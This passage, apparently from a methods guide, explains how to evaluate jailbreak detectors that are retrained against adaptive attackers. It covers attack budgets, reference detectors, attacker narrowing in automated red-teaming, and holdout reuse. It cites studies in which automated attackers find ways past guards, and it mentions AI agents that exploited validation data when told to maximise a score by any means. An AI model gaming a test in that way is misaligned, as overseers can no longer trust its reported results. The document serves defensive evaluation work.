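If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares a detector that misses 1% of attempts with a retrained one that misses 0.5%.

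| Attempts | Success at 1% per attempt | Success at 0.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

Halving the miss rate cuts attackers' success rate within 100 attempts from 63% to 39%. Keeping the old detector but allowing attackers 50 attempts instead of 100 also lowers it to 39%. Readers can't tell these two cases apart unless they know how many attempts the attackers had.

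The size of the budget also affects how easily an improvement can be detected. At 500 attempts, both detectors appear ineffective. At 10 attempts, an evaluator with 50 attack goals would expect about five successes against the old detector and two or three against the new one, a difference too small to detect reliably. Reporting success within k attempts for several values of k is therefore better. This takes little extra work, because an evaluator who records which attempt first succeeded on each goal can calculate the rate for every smaller budget. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), for example, reports success at ten budgets from 10 to 100 attempts.

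Two attack budgets with the same number of attempts can still be unequal. An attacker who sees the detector's score after each attempt learns more than one who sees only whether the prompt passed. Using a stronger language model to write the attacks, or giving a human team an extra day, can help the attacker as much as extra attempts. The evaluator should hold all of these fixed, along with the list of goals, and report them.

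Large budgets also magnify mistakes in judging success. If success means that the model gave a harmful reply, a person or program has to judge the replies, and a single false positive is enough to record a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false positive in k attempts as 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the judge's false-positive rate and its errors are independent. With f at 1% and 100 attempts per goal, the judge would record a success on about 63% of goals even if every attack had failed. A person should therefore check the recorded successes, as in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

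### When attempts are not independent

The formula understates the risk if later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, as they may be when an adaptive attacker learns from failures. It overstates the risk if a program keeps submitting near-copies of one failed prompt, because each new attempt gains little. If the detector always gives the same label to the same prompt, it will flag an identical copy of a failed prompt every time, even over a hundred attempts.

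The result also depends on how success rates vary between goals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that applying the formula to the average success rate generally gives a different answer from applying it to each goal's success rate and averaging the results. The table shows how large the difference can be when the average chance of success per attempt is 1%.

| How the chance varies between goals | Success within 100 attempts | Success within 1,000 attempts |
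|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 63% | almost 100% |
| 2% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 43% | 50% |
| 10% for a tenth of the goals, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% |
| A smooth spread, with most goals very hard | 22% | 37% |

A single-attempt miss rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. The only reliable way to measure that is to test repeated attempts.

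The last row uses a model from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), in which each request has its own chance of success. Those chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β (0.1 and 9.9 in the table). For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that succeed is approximately

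1 − N^(−α) × Γ(α + β) / Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Under this model the share of goals still unbroken falls slowly, as a power of N. If every goal had the same chance, it would fall exponentially.

Fitting such a curve to a test with few attempts may not reliably predict the risk at a much larger budget. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried this on attacks against language models and reports that it failed. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others rarely did, and a single beta curve cannot represent both groups. The researchers made 100 attempts per request and drew no conclusions about larger budgets. Evaluators of detectors would do well to limit their conclusions to the budgets they tested, too.

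### Cost to the first success

Another way to measure an attacker's difficulty is to record how many attempts, minutes or dollars the first success takes. If attempts are independent and the classifier misses each one with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Halving the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles that average from 100 to 200.

Some goals remain unbroken when attackers reach their attempt limit, so the number of attempts needed to break them is unknown. Suppose the limit is 100 attempts and the evaluator averages only the successful attacks. The average is about 42 attempts against a detector with a 1% miss rate and 46 against one with a 0.5% miss rate, so a doubling in the attempts needed looks like a 10% increase. The median over all goals, including unbroken ones, shows the difference better, at 69 attempts for the weaker detector and "more than 100" for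 the stronger one. A chart of the share of goals still unbroken after each attempt is better still, because it shows how often attackers succeed and how quickly.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and speed in one score. The ordinary success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole query budget. The paper's score gives a successful attack less credit the more steps it took, and a failed attack gets zero. This is convenient for ranking attacks, but a fall in the score could mean fewer successes, slower ones, or both.

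Researchers were timing attacks on a retrained classifier before chatbots became popular. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, worked on a classifier that filtered a language model's story continuations to keep out descriptions of injuries. Contractors looked for examples that the classifier got wrong, and the researchers trained on what they found. The average time to find a new failure then rose:

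| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors with a search tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Performance on ordinary data didn't change, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the improvement. If the contractors worked at a steady pace, taking twice as long means each attempt was about half as likely to succeed, as in the example above.

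The two rows also show why attackers need the same tools before and after training. If contractors had worked without the tool before training and with it afterwards, the time would have risen only from 20 to 26 minutes. With the opposite switch, it would have risen from 13 to 44. People also improve with practice, which can make a better detector look no harder to beat. An evaluator can control for this by having each person attack both versions in random order, without telling them which is which.

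### A reference detector that never changes

A frozen reference detector is a detector that the evaluator keeps unchanged throughout the project and uses to measure the attackers. D0 is the obvious choice because the operator already has it. A published detector from outside the retraining loop is a useful second reference because it shares less history with the current detector.

In each round, the attackers get the same budget against the reference detector and the current one. If they succeed less often than before against the current detector but as often as before against the reference, the current detector has probably improved. If they succeed less often against both, they may have become worse at attacking, and the accuracy curve should not count as evidence of progress until someone finds out why.

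Replaying stored attacks on the reference, as in D0's row of the cross-round table, takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret because attackers tuned those prompts against other versions of the classifier.

Pahwa and colleagues show why it helps to test each side against a fixed opponent. In their main experiment, the attacker hid known security weaknesses in changes to software and the defender reviewed the changes. The attacker evaded the current defender about 14% of the time, with no trend over training, because both sides improved at about the same rate. The improvement was visible in tests against the original opponents, where the attacker's success rate rose from 19% to 37% and the defender's accuracy rose from 62% to 89%.

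They then applied the method to jailbreaks, with an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a guard that screens prompts for a separate language model. Their outside reference was WildGuard, a published guard model. The share of the attacker's prompts that got past WildGuard and drew a harmful reply rose from 12.4% at the start of training to 27.8% at the end. The table gives the final attacker's success with each guard in place.

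| Guard | Final attacker's success |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, never in the loop | 27.8% |
| Co-trained guard, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Co-trained guard, halfway through | 31.5% |
| Co-trained guard, final version | 9.3% |
| Guard trained against an attacker that never changed | 18.6% |

The same attacker succeeded three times as often against WildGuard, so the final guard's 9.3% is not the result of a weak attacker. The last row suggests that training against an adapting attacker also helps, since a guard trained against a fixed attacker let through twice as many attacks. The comparison with WildGuard favors the co-trained guard, which had trained against this attacker. The gap was smaller but still substantial on a public test set that neither side had trained on, where attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time with the co-trained guard and 8.9% with WildGuard.

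A weak attacker may also leave the detector worse trained. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained a language model to resist attacks from another model. When both started from scratch, the defender dominated, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. That defender did worse on all four public attack benchmarks than one whose opponent had trained beforehand. Attack success on one benchmark was 32% instead of 22%, but the size of the difference is uncertain because results varied widely between the three training runs.

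Once the attackers beat a reference nearly every time, it can no longer be used to measure further gains in their strength. Measuring success within fewer attempts can make some of those gains visible again, and so can using a harder reference. An evaluator who adds a harder reference should run it alongside the old one for at least one round so that the old and new results can be compared.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

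An attack program can be strong but narrow. If it finds a technique that works and uses it for nearly every prompt, the detector trains on thousands of prompts but learns about only one technique.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava measured this narrowing in November 2026. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter language model rewarded for each successful attack. The defender was a smaller language model trained to refuse the successful attacks while still answering harmless requests. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. Because the defender was not a separate classifier, the study shows how attackers behave under this kind of training but provides little evidence about how accurate a detector would be.

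The study's measure, Attack Diversity Retention, compares the attacker with its untrained self:

1. For each of 26 harmful requests, the attacker writes eight attacks.
2. A separate model converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each request, the evaluator calculates the average distance between every pair of attacks.
4. The evaluator adds these averages over all requests and divides by the same total for the untrained attacker.

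A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as at the start, and 0.75 means a quarter of the variety has been lost. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the value had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack beat a frozen copy of the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

Diversity fell unevenly. In two of the runs it first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66, and one run later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again, so an evaluator who checked only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike on this measure. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. Their confidence intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so some narrowing is clear but its size is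 less certain. Tava chose to stop training after seeing interim results, which can make the final figures look more certain than they are.

The attacks in this study became narrower but stayed strong. Their typical success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three attacker updates to 40% in the last three, so the defender's accuracy would have fallen. Narrowing can make an accuracy curve misleading once the defender learns to detect the favored technique. One category, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals, grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. Suppose a detector catches 90% of that category and 50% of everything else, and the category's share of all attacks also grows from 14% to 63%. Recall then rises from 56% to 75% without any change in the detector. Reporting recall for each category, or weighting the categories by their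 first-round shares, removes this effect.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause of the reduction with three new runs. One repeated the original setup, one left the defender unchanged, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

| Attacker diversity, relative to the start | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender retrained | 0.89 | 0.55 |
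| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Defender retrained, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The attacker's range of attacks narrowed soonest against the frozen defender, so a changing opponent cannot be the main cause. Tava's explanation is that the attacker is rewarded only for success. Attacks similar to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, so training favored more attacks like them. The exact timing may be partly luck, because there was only one run of each kind, and the first two already differed noticeably after two updates, when their setups were still identical. An automated attacker left running against an unchanging detector is still likely to repeat itself.

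The follow-up also shows that the choice of diversity measure matters. Over the last four updates with a retrained defender, between 83% and 88% of the training attacks began with the same four words. Yet a measure based on shared three-word phrases barely changed, because the rest of the wording still varied. Counting how many attacks share the most common opening takes almost no effort and would have caught the problem. A person should also read a sample from each round, since two prompts can use the same technique in completely different words.

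In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker also settled on a few framings. Training against it cut attack success from 23.7% to 1.7% on one public benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks in a different style. The researchers think the narrow range of training attacks may explain the difference, though they did not test this. Two existing techniques for keeping a model's word choices varied did little or nothing to restore the variety of attack strategies.

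Diversity needs to be considered alongside attack strength, because a program that produces random text would score very well on distance between attacks but would rarely fool a classifier. Tava's test for narrowing therefore also required attack success against the frozen defender to have risen by at least 10 points.

### A fresh adaptive attack on the final version

If the project stops after three rounds of retraining, nobody has attacked D3. The evaluator has to collect one more set of attacks, A4, aimed at D3, and leave it out of training.

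A defence that did well in earlier tests can still fail against attacks designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere broke 12 published defences by tailoring attacks to each one. Most of these defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

The attackers in the final test should know that the detector has changed and be free to adapt. They should also attack D0 with the same budget, to show whether the final version is harder for equally skilled attackers to beat. If they fail to beat the final version, the report should state how hard they tried, because even 300 independent attempts without a success are compatible with a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

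*Safin-1.5* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a loop that collects new attacks against each version of the model before retraining, so it can find weaknesses that the previous update introduced. When the current version already resists most attacks in the usual validation set, the loop switches to a harder set and checks that performance on the old one does not fall by more than a fixed amount.

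The researchers also tested the result on two kinds of attack that the loop does not use. Success fell from 82% to 14% for the first and from 65% to 32% for the second, which adapts over several turns of conversation. These drops are encouraging, but they don't show that fresh collection was the reason, because a fixed training method starting from the same model also reached 14% on the first attack. The system retrains the language model itself instead of a separate detector. The results also appear to cover only one round, so they can't show what happens to the attacks over many rounds.

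Automated attacks are easy to repeat and good for comparing versions, but human attackers can notice something odd in a reply and try an idea that no one had programmed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both kinds of test, including thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most forbidden questions. Under its grading instructions, an attack succeeds only if the reply covers a minimum number of topics from a list written for the question, so a reply that gets past the detector but gives little useful information doesn't count.

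For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues again used human attackers, with support from HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organization FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the system. Even if attacks on an early version find no flaws, the version that the company deploys still needs to be tested.

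### How strong an attacker to assume

An operator might reply that an attacker with unlimited time will beat almost any detector, and that most deployments never face one. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power and says that it does not try to measure how hard each defence is to break. For a company that wants to know whether casual misuse has fallen, that difficulty may be the right thing to measure.

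Operators can also limit attempts. Suppose a service suspends an account after five flagged prompts and its detector misses 1% of attacks. Someone with one account has about a 5% chance of getting a prompt through before the suspension. Someone with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 63% again. *ContextualJailbreak* found that limiting attempts helped stronger models considerably but weaker ones very little, because attackers needed few attempts to break the weaker ones. A limit is therefore useful mainly when the detector is already good.

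The reply is reasonable as long as the assumed budget is realistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence is not truly secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it, and many attackers can afford that. An attacker may also practise on a similar detector where no one counts the attempts. Once one determined person has found a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it and succeed on their first try. The evaluator should therefore base the main budget on the most capable attacker whose success would matter, and also report results for smaller budgets that represent everyday misuse.

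## Reusing prompts from the training loop as test prompts

After a few rounds of retraining, an operator has thousands of labelled attack prompts but few unused ones. Reusing these prompts to test the next version of the detector saves time and money, but it can make the detector look much better than it is. This happens when the detector has trained on the test prompts, when the test prompts are ones the old detector missed, when a team checks the same held-out set too often, or when one flawed judge labels everything.

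### Testing on prompts the detector has trained on

A classifier can label a training prompt correctly because it has memorised it. Memorisation also helps with close variants, which is the reason for the rule of splitting the data by seed prompt before anyone writes variants. The usual sign of memorisation is a large gain on data from the training loop with little or no gain on the held-out set. For example, if retraining raises recall from 40% to 97% on the latest round's training prompts but only from 70% to 71% on the held-out set, the classifier has learned little beyond that round's prompts.

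Removing duplicates doesn't fully solve this. Shire and Kim built their 419 harmless security prompts only from training seeds and removed anything that matched a test set, but most of the benefit was still on test prompts that resembled the added ones. To check whether they had added too few prompts, they repeated the experiment with 100, 200 and 300. They conclude that the benefit did not carry over to outside prompts at any of these sizes.

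The remedy is to report recall on training prompts as a check on training, and to base any claim of improvement on prompts with different seeds and, ideally, different authors. The check is still useful because a detector that misses many of its training prompts may have been given some wrong labels or stopped training too early.

### Testing on the old detector's misses

Retraining loops collect attacks that the detector missed. Chen and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful only if the detector classifies it as benign. A test set made of these attacks is biased even if the retrained detector has never seen them.

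Suppose two detectors each catch 9,000 of 10,000 attacks, and half of each one's misses are also misses for the other:

| | New detector caught | New detector missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector caught | 8,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Old detector missed | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

On the old detector's 1,000 misses, recall rises from 0% to 50%, although both detectors have the same total recall. On the new detector's misses, the result would be reversed, with 50% for the old detector and 0% for the new one. The new detector could still score 50% on the old one's misses if it were worse overall. For example, if it caught only 8,300 of the attacks that the old one caught, its total recall would be 88%, compared with 90% for the old one.

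This test counts the newly caught attacks and leaves out the newly missed ones. The problem is obvious when the old detector scores exactly zero. It is harder to notice when the test set mixes the old detector's misses with other prompts, because the old detector's score is then low but not zero.

One way to measure the bias is to train the old detector again on its original data with a different random seed, then run it on the attacks the old detector missed. It hasn't been trained on the new attacks, so any it catches show how much a detector can appear to improve by chance. It is better to keep every attack collected, including those the old detector caught, and run both the old detector and the one retrained on the new attacks on all of them. An operator who has already discarded the caught attacks has to collect a new sample.

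Selecting only the prompts that the old detector missed also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 prompts labelled as attacks are harmless, and the old detector correctly passes all of them. They are then counted as misses, and make up 10% of the 1,000 misses but only 1% of the full set. A new detector could raise its score on the misses by up to ten percentage points by wrongly flagging these harmless prompts.

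### The debate over test sets collected against a model

Researchers who study language understanding have argued about this kind of test set for years. Its supporters argue that ordinary tests become too easy to tell good models apart. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that this is a problem and note that reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much test data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Making a test hard again by choosing examples that current models get wrong takes little effort.

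But they argue that a new model can top the ranking on such a test either by making fewer errors than the model used to select the examples, or just by making errors on other examples, which the test leaves out. The selection can also leave out whole skills that the old model had already mastered, so nobody would notice if a new model lost them. A test built from a detector's misses therefore can't show whether the retrained detector now misses examples it used to catch.

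Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested these concerns on 18 language models and four datasets. They ran an algorithm that removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model, using each of the 18 models in turn. The remaining examples were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

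The models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. Models built on the same pretrained base as the filtering model usually fell several places, and none rose. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples whose correct label human annotators had disputed. Phang and colleagues found signs of similar effects in two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, though two datasets were too few for firm conclusions. They think such tests can be useful but advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to create it.

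A retrained detector usually has the same base as its predecessor, so a test made from the predecessor's misses is likely to overstate the new version's accuracy relative to the old one and understate it relative to an unrelated detector.

Missed attacks can still be useful training data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected training data in three ways and tested the resulting models on independent examples. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a paragraph. One group of crowdworkers wrote statements without seeing any model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds.

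Experts wrote the test set of about 1,000 examples without a model in the loop. On this set, the model trained on statements from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. McNemar's test gave p < 0.01 for that comparison and p < 0.05 for the comparison with the unchanging model. A different model, which had played no part in the collection, also improved, from 69.1% accuracy to 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with the third group's data.

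The benefit appeared late. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy after the first four rounds, so a team that stopped there might have concluded that adversarial collection didn't work. The benefit was also limited to the ten paragraphs used in the study. On two other public test sets, all the trained models performed about as well as the model they started from. An operator could similarly find that retraining improves accuracy on prompts from its own service but does little for prompts from elsewhere.

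Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer use of adversarial collection, in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. The equal-budget attacks on D0 and the final version, described earlier, are a comparison of this kind.

### Choosing a detector with the held-out set

A held-out set can lose its value even if no prompt in it enters the training data. Each time a team uses the score to decide which version to keep or what to try next, the next version depends a little on those prompts. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

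Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them on the same 1,000 prompts. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 1.87 standard deviations above average, or 91.8%, and the team would report a 1.8-point gain that doesn't exist.

Versions of one detector usually make many of the same errors, which reduces the problem. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the expected exaggeration halves to about 0.9 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is about this effect. Having few seed prompts makes the problem worse. If the 1,000 prompts are worth only 149 independent ones, as in the earlier example, and the versions' errors are otherwise independent, the exaggeration grows to about 4.6 points.

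*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a student project by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), illustrates the mistake. The researchers attacked a classifier of film reviews, retrained it on the attacks and repeated this 100 times. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%. But they used the dataset's development portion both to compare training settings and to report the final accuracy, even though the dataset has a separate test portion of 2,210 reviews.

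Choosing the best of the ten retraining settings in the paper's tables can't by itself explain a rise that large. The published fractions imply 428 reviews, and if those reviews are independent, that choice would add about four points by chance. The classifier probably became harder to attack with that method, but 49% may be too high, and readers don't know how it would have done on the unused reviews.

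### Why adaptive choices break the usual guarantee

If a team writes down all its candidate detectors before looking at any results, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the test can be. For k detectors and n independent test prompts, the chance that at least one measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 100 detectors and 1,000 prompts, this gives a 95% guarantee that every measured accuracy is within 6.4 points of the true one. The margin grows slowly with the number of detectors, from 4.3 points for one to 8.0 points for 10,000.

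The bound adds up a small chance of error for each detector on the list, so the list can't depend on the test results. In a retraining project it usually does, because the team continues with D1's recipe if D1 scores well and tries something else if it scores badly. With a different sample of 1,000 prompts, D1 would have had a different score and the team might have built a different D2.

The bound would therefore have to cover every detector the team might have built. A score on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so two results have about a million possible pairs of scores, each of which could lead the team to build a different third detector. The pair the team actually gets depends on which prompts are in the test set.

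Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the problem using random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their program kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

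A team does something similar when it chooses training sources by checking how each one affects results on the held-out set. The final detector reflects all the choices that happened to suit those prompts, even though each check may look harmless.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which lets a team ask many questions of a held-out set while learning little about its contents. A program holds the set and answers each question as follows:

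1. It measures the detector's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as four points, after adding a small random amount to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The team learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
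5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the classifier from overfitting to the held-out set. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried information about the label, and the program still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout needs some adapting for a retraining loop. A detector usually does much better on its training prompts than on new ones, so the gap between the two scores would exceed the threshold and use up part of the budget nearly every round. Thresholdout's mathematics still holds if another dataset replaces the training set, so the evaluator can use the tuning portion instead. The budget then falls only when the tuning and held-out scores differ by more than the threshold.

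Most evaluations have too few held-out prompts for the formal guarantee. If a team asks 20 questions with a budget of five and wants every answer to be within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, the paper's theorem requires more than 20 million held-out prompts. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiments than the proof requires and still avoided overfitting, so the method may work on smaller sets, but without the guarantee.

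### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solve a narrower problem. A competition needs to know how good the best entry so far is, and doesn't need an accurate score for every entry. Their method publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best:

1. The organiser measures the new detector's error rate on the held-out set.
2. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than a fixed margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin and publishes it as the new best.
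3. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best again. The team learns only that the new detector did not improve enough.

In a variant without a fixed margin, the organiser calculates the margin as the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences between the two detectors' results, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If a new detector newly catches 60 of 1,000 attacks and newly misses 30, the gain is 3 points and the margin is about 0.9, so the organiser publishes the new score. If the counts are 50 and 45, the gain is 0.5 points and the margin is about 1.0, so the organiser keeps the old score. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as a rough guide to significance, and it is too lenient to be the final test of an improvement.

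The Ladder limits overfitting because it publishes only a few improvements in any sequence of results, which leaves far fewer possible histories of published scores. When competitors deliberately exploit an ordinary leaderboard, its error can grow with the square root of the number of entries. The Ladder's worst-case error grows much more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of that number. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 entries from a real competition, where it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

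Withholding scores need not slow development much. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents told only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

Their version also gives a usable error bound. With 5,000 test examples and at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence that all seven bounds hold. With 1,000 examples, the margins are 5.3 and 10.5 points. An operator who wants to confirm a three-point gain would need a larger test set or a fresh one.

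The Ladder has two drawbacks in a retraining loop. It never reports a decline, so the operator has to use other data to check for forgetting. It also assumes that each team submits a single sequence of entries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several teams that use the same held-out set and exchange results would create the same problem.

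### How much overfitting occurs in practice

The theoretical worst cases seem rare in ordinary machine learning. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, which at first looks like overfitting.

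Recent models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. Overfitting would have made them lose the most, because their developers had the most past results to learn from. Each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on one new test and 1.1 on the other, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The researchers conclude that the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to copy the original selection process.

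*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part hidden until the end. Competitions had up to 35,000 entries, but any overfitting among the top entries was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had small test sets or hidden data that differed from the visible data. One of these exceptions had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

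Blum and Hardt offer one explanation. If people use the score mainly to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best, they are already following something like the Ladder.

How far do these findings apply to adversarial retraining? None of the studies tested a loop in which new attacks respond to each version of a detector. A team that trains ten similar versions and sees only an overall score for each is in much the same position as a Kaggle participant, and will probably overfit very little. But adversarial loops often differ in ways that make overfitting more likely:

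- The test sets are smaller. A thousand variants of 50 seeds resemble the competition with seven people more than they resemble 10,000 independent examples.
- The team may see the prompts. Someone who reads the held-out attacks that D3 missed and writes similar training examples passes on far more information than a score does.
- Only later versions benefit. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examines whether rankings remain valid when researchers tune every model on the test data. In a retraining loop, D0 predates the held-out results, so any exaggeration favours its successors.
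- A program may be making the choices, and it will exploit the test set if that raises its score.

Bertran and colleagues provide some evidence on the last point. When their agents received a neutral instruction, the results mostly carried over to hidden data. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden-data score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

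They also developed a test for this that a detector team could adapt. One agent summarises the successful method in a very short prompt, and a fresh agent tries to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data, without the validation data. If the improvement disappears, the checkpoint is flagged as exploited. The test caught all the exploited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. For a detector, an engineer who has never seen the held-out results could retrain D5 from a few lines of instructions. If its advantage over D4 disappears, the original gain may have come from the held-out prompts.

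The reassuring studies are therefore a good reason not to worry each time someone checks a score, but they don't justify training on the held-out prompts that the classifier got wrong, or letting an automated system optimise against the held-out set for months.

### One judge for both training and test labels

Operators often use a language model to judge which prompts are attacks because it is cheap. If the same judge labels both the training and test prompts, the classifier learns the judge's mistakes and the test counts them as correct.

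Suppose a test has 1,000 real attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The judge labels 100 of the attacks as harmless and 50 of the harmless prompts as attacks.

| | Accuracy by the judge's labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that copies the judge | 100% | 92.5% |
| Detector that is always right | 92.5% | 100% |

The test ranks the worse detector above the better one. Each round of a retraining loop adds more of the judge's labels to the training data, so measured accuracy can rise just because the detector agrees with the judge more often. Adding test prompts doesn't help, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on them. An operator who retrains a detector on its own labels runs a similar risk.

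It is a warning sign when a detector agrees with the judge more often than careful human reviewers do. If reviewers agree with the judge on 95% of prompts and the detector agrees on 99%, the detector has probably learned some of the judge's errors.

The most reliable remedy is to have the test set labelled by people who did not label the training data. Wallace and colleagues' procedure for checking their training data is a good model. At least three workers labelled each statement without seeing its original label. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the researchers kept the statement only if four of the five agreed. Nobody could both write statements and check them. This process removed about 30% of the ordinary statements and 37% of those written against the retrained model, which suggests that adversarial data need more checking.

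Discarding every disputed prompt can remove borderline requests, which are often the ones an operator most wants to handle well. Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless mistakes from unclear instructions and from real differences of interpretation. Evaluators can correct the mistakes and rewrite the instructions. Where informed people still disagree, evaluators can report results on the disputed prompts separately instead of treating one answer as correct.

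People need to label only some of the prompts. In the earlier comparison of two detectors on 1,000 attacks, only the 90 prompts on which the detectors disagreed affected the estimated gain. If people labelled those 90 without knowing which detector had flagged each one, they would correct most of the labelling errors that affect the comparison. They should also check a random sample of the rest, including prompts that the judge labelled harmless, because both detectors may have learned the same error. A second judge model can help find doubtful labels, but two language models may make the same mistakes.

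### Rotating, sealed and newly written test sets

Regular feedback and an untouched test set are hard to get from the same prompts, so an operator that expects many rounds should divide its test prompts by purpose:

| Test set | When the evaluator uses it | What the training team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating | Every round, for a few rounds | Whether the new version clearly beats the best so far |
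| Sealed | Once, on the version chosen for release | Nothing until the team has made its choice |
| Newly written | After the final version is fixed | Nothing until training has ended |

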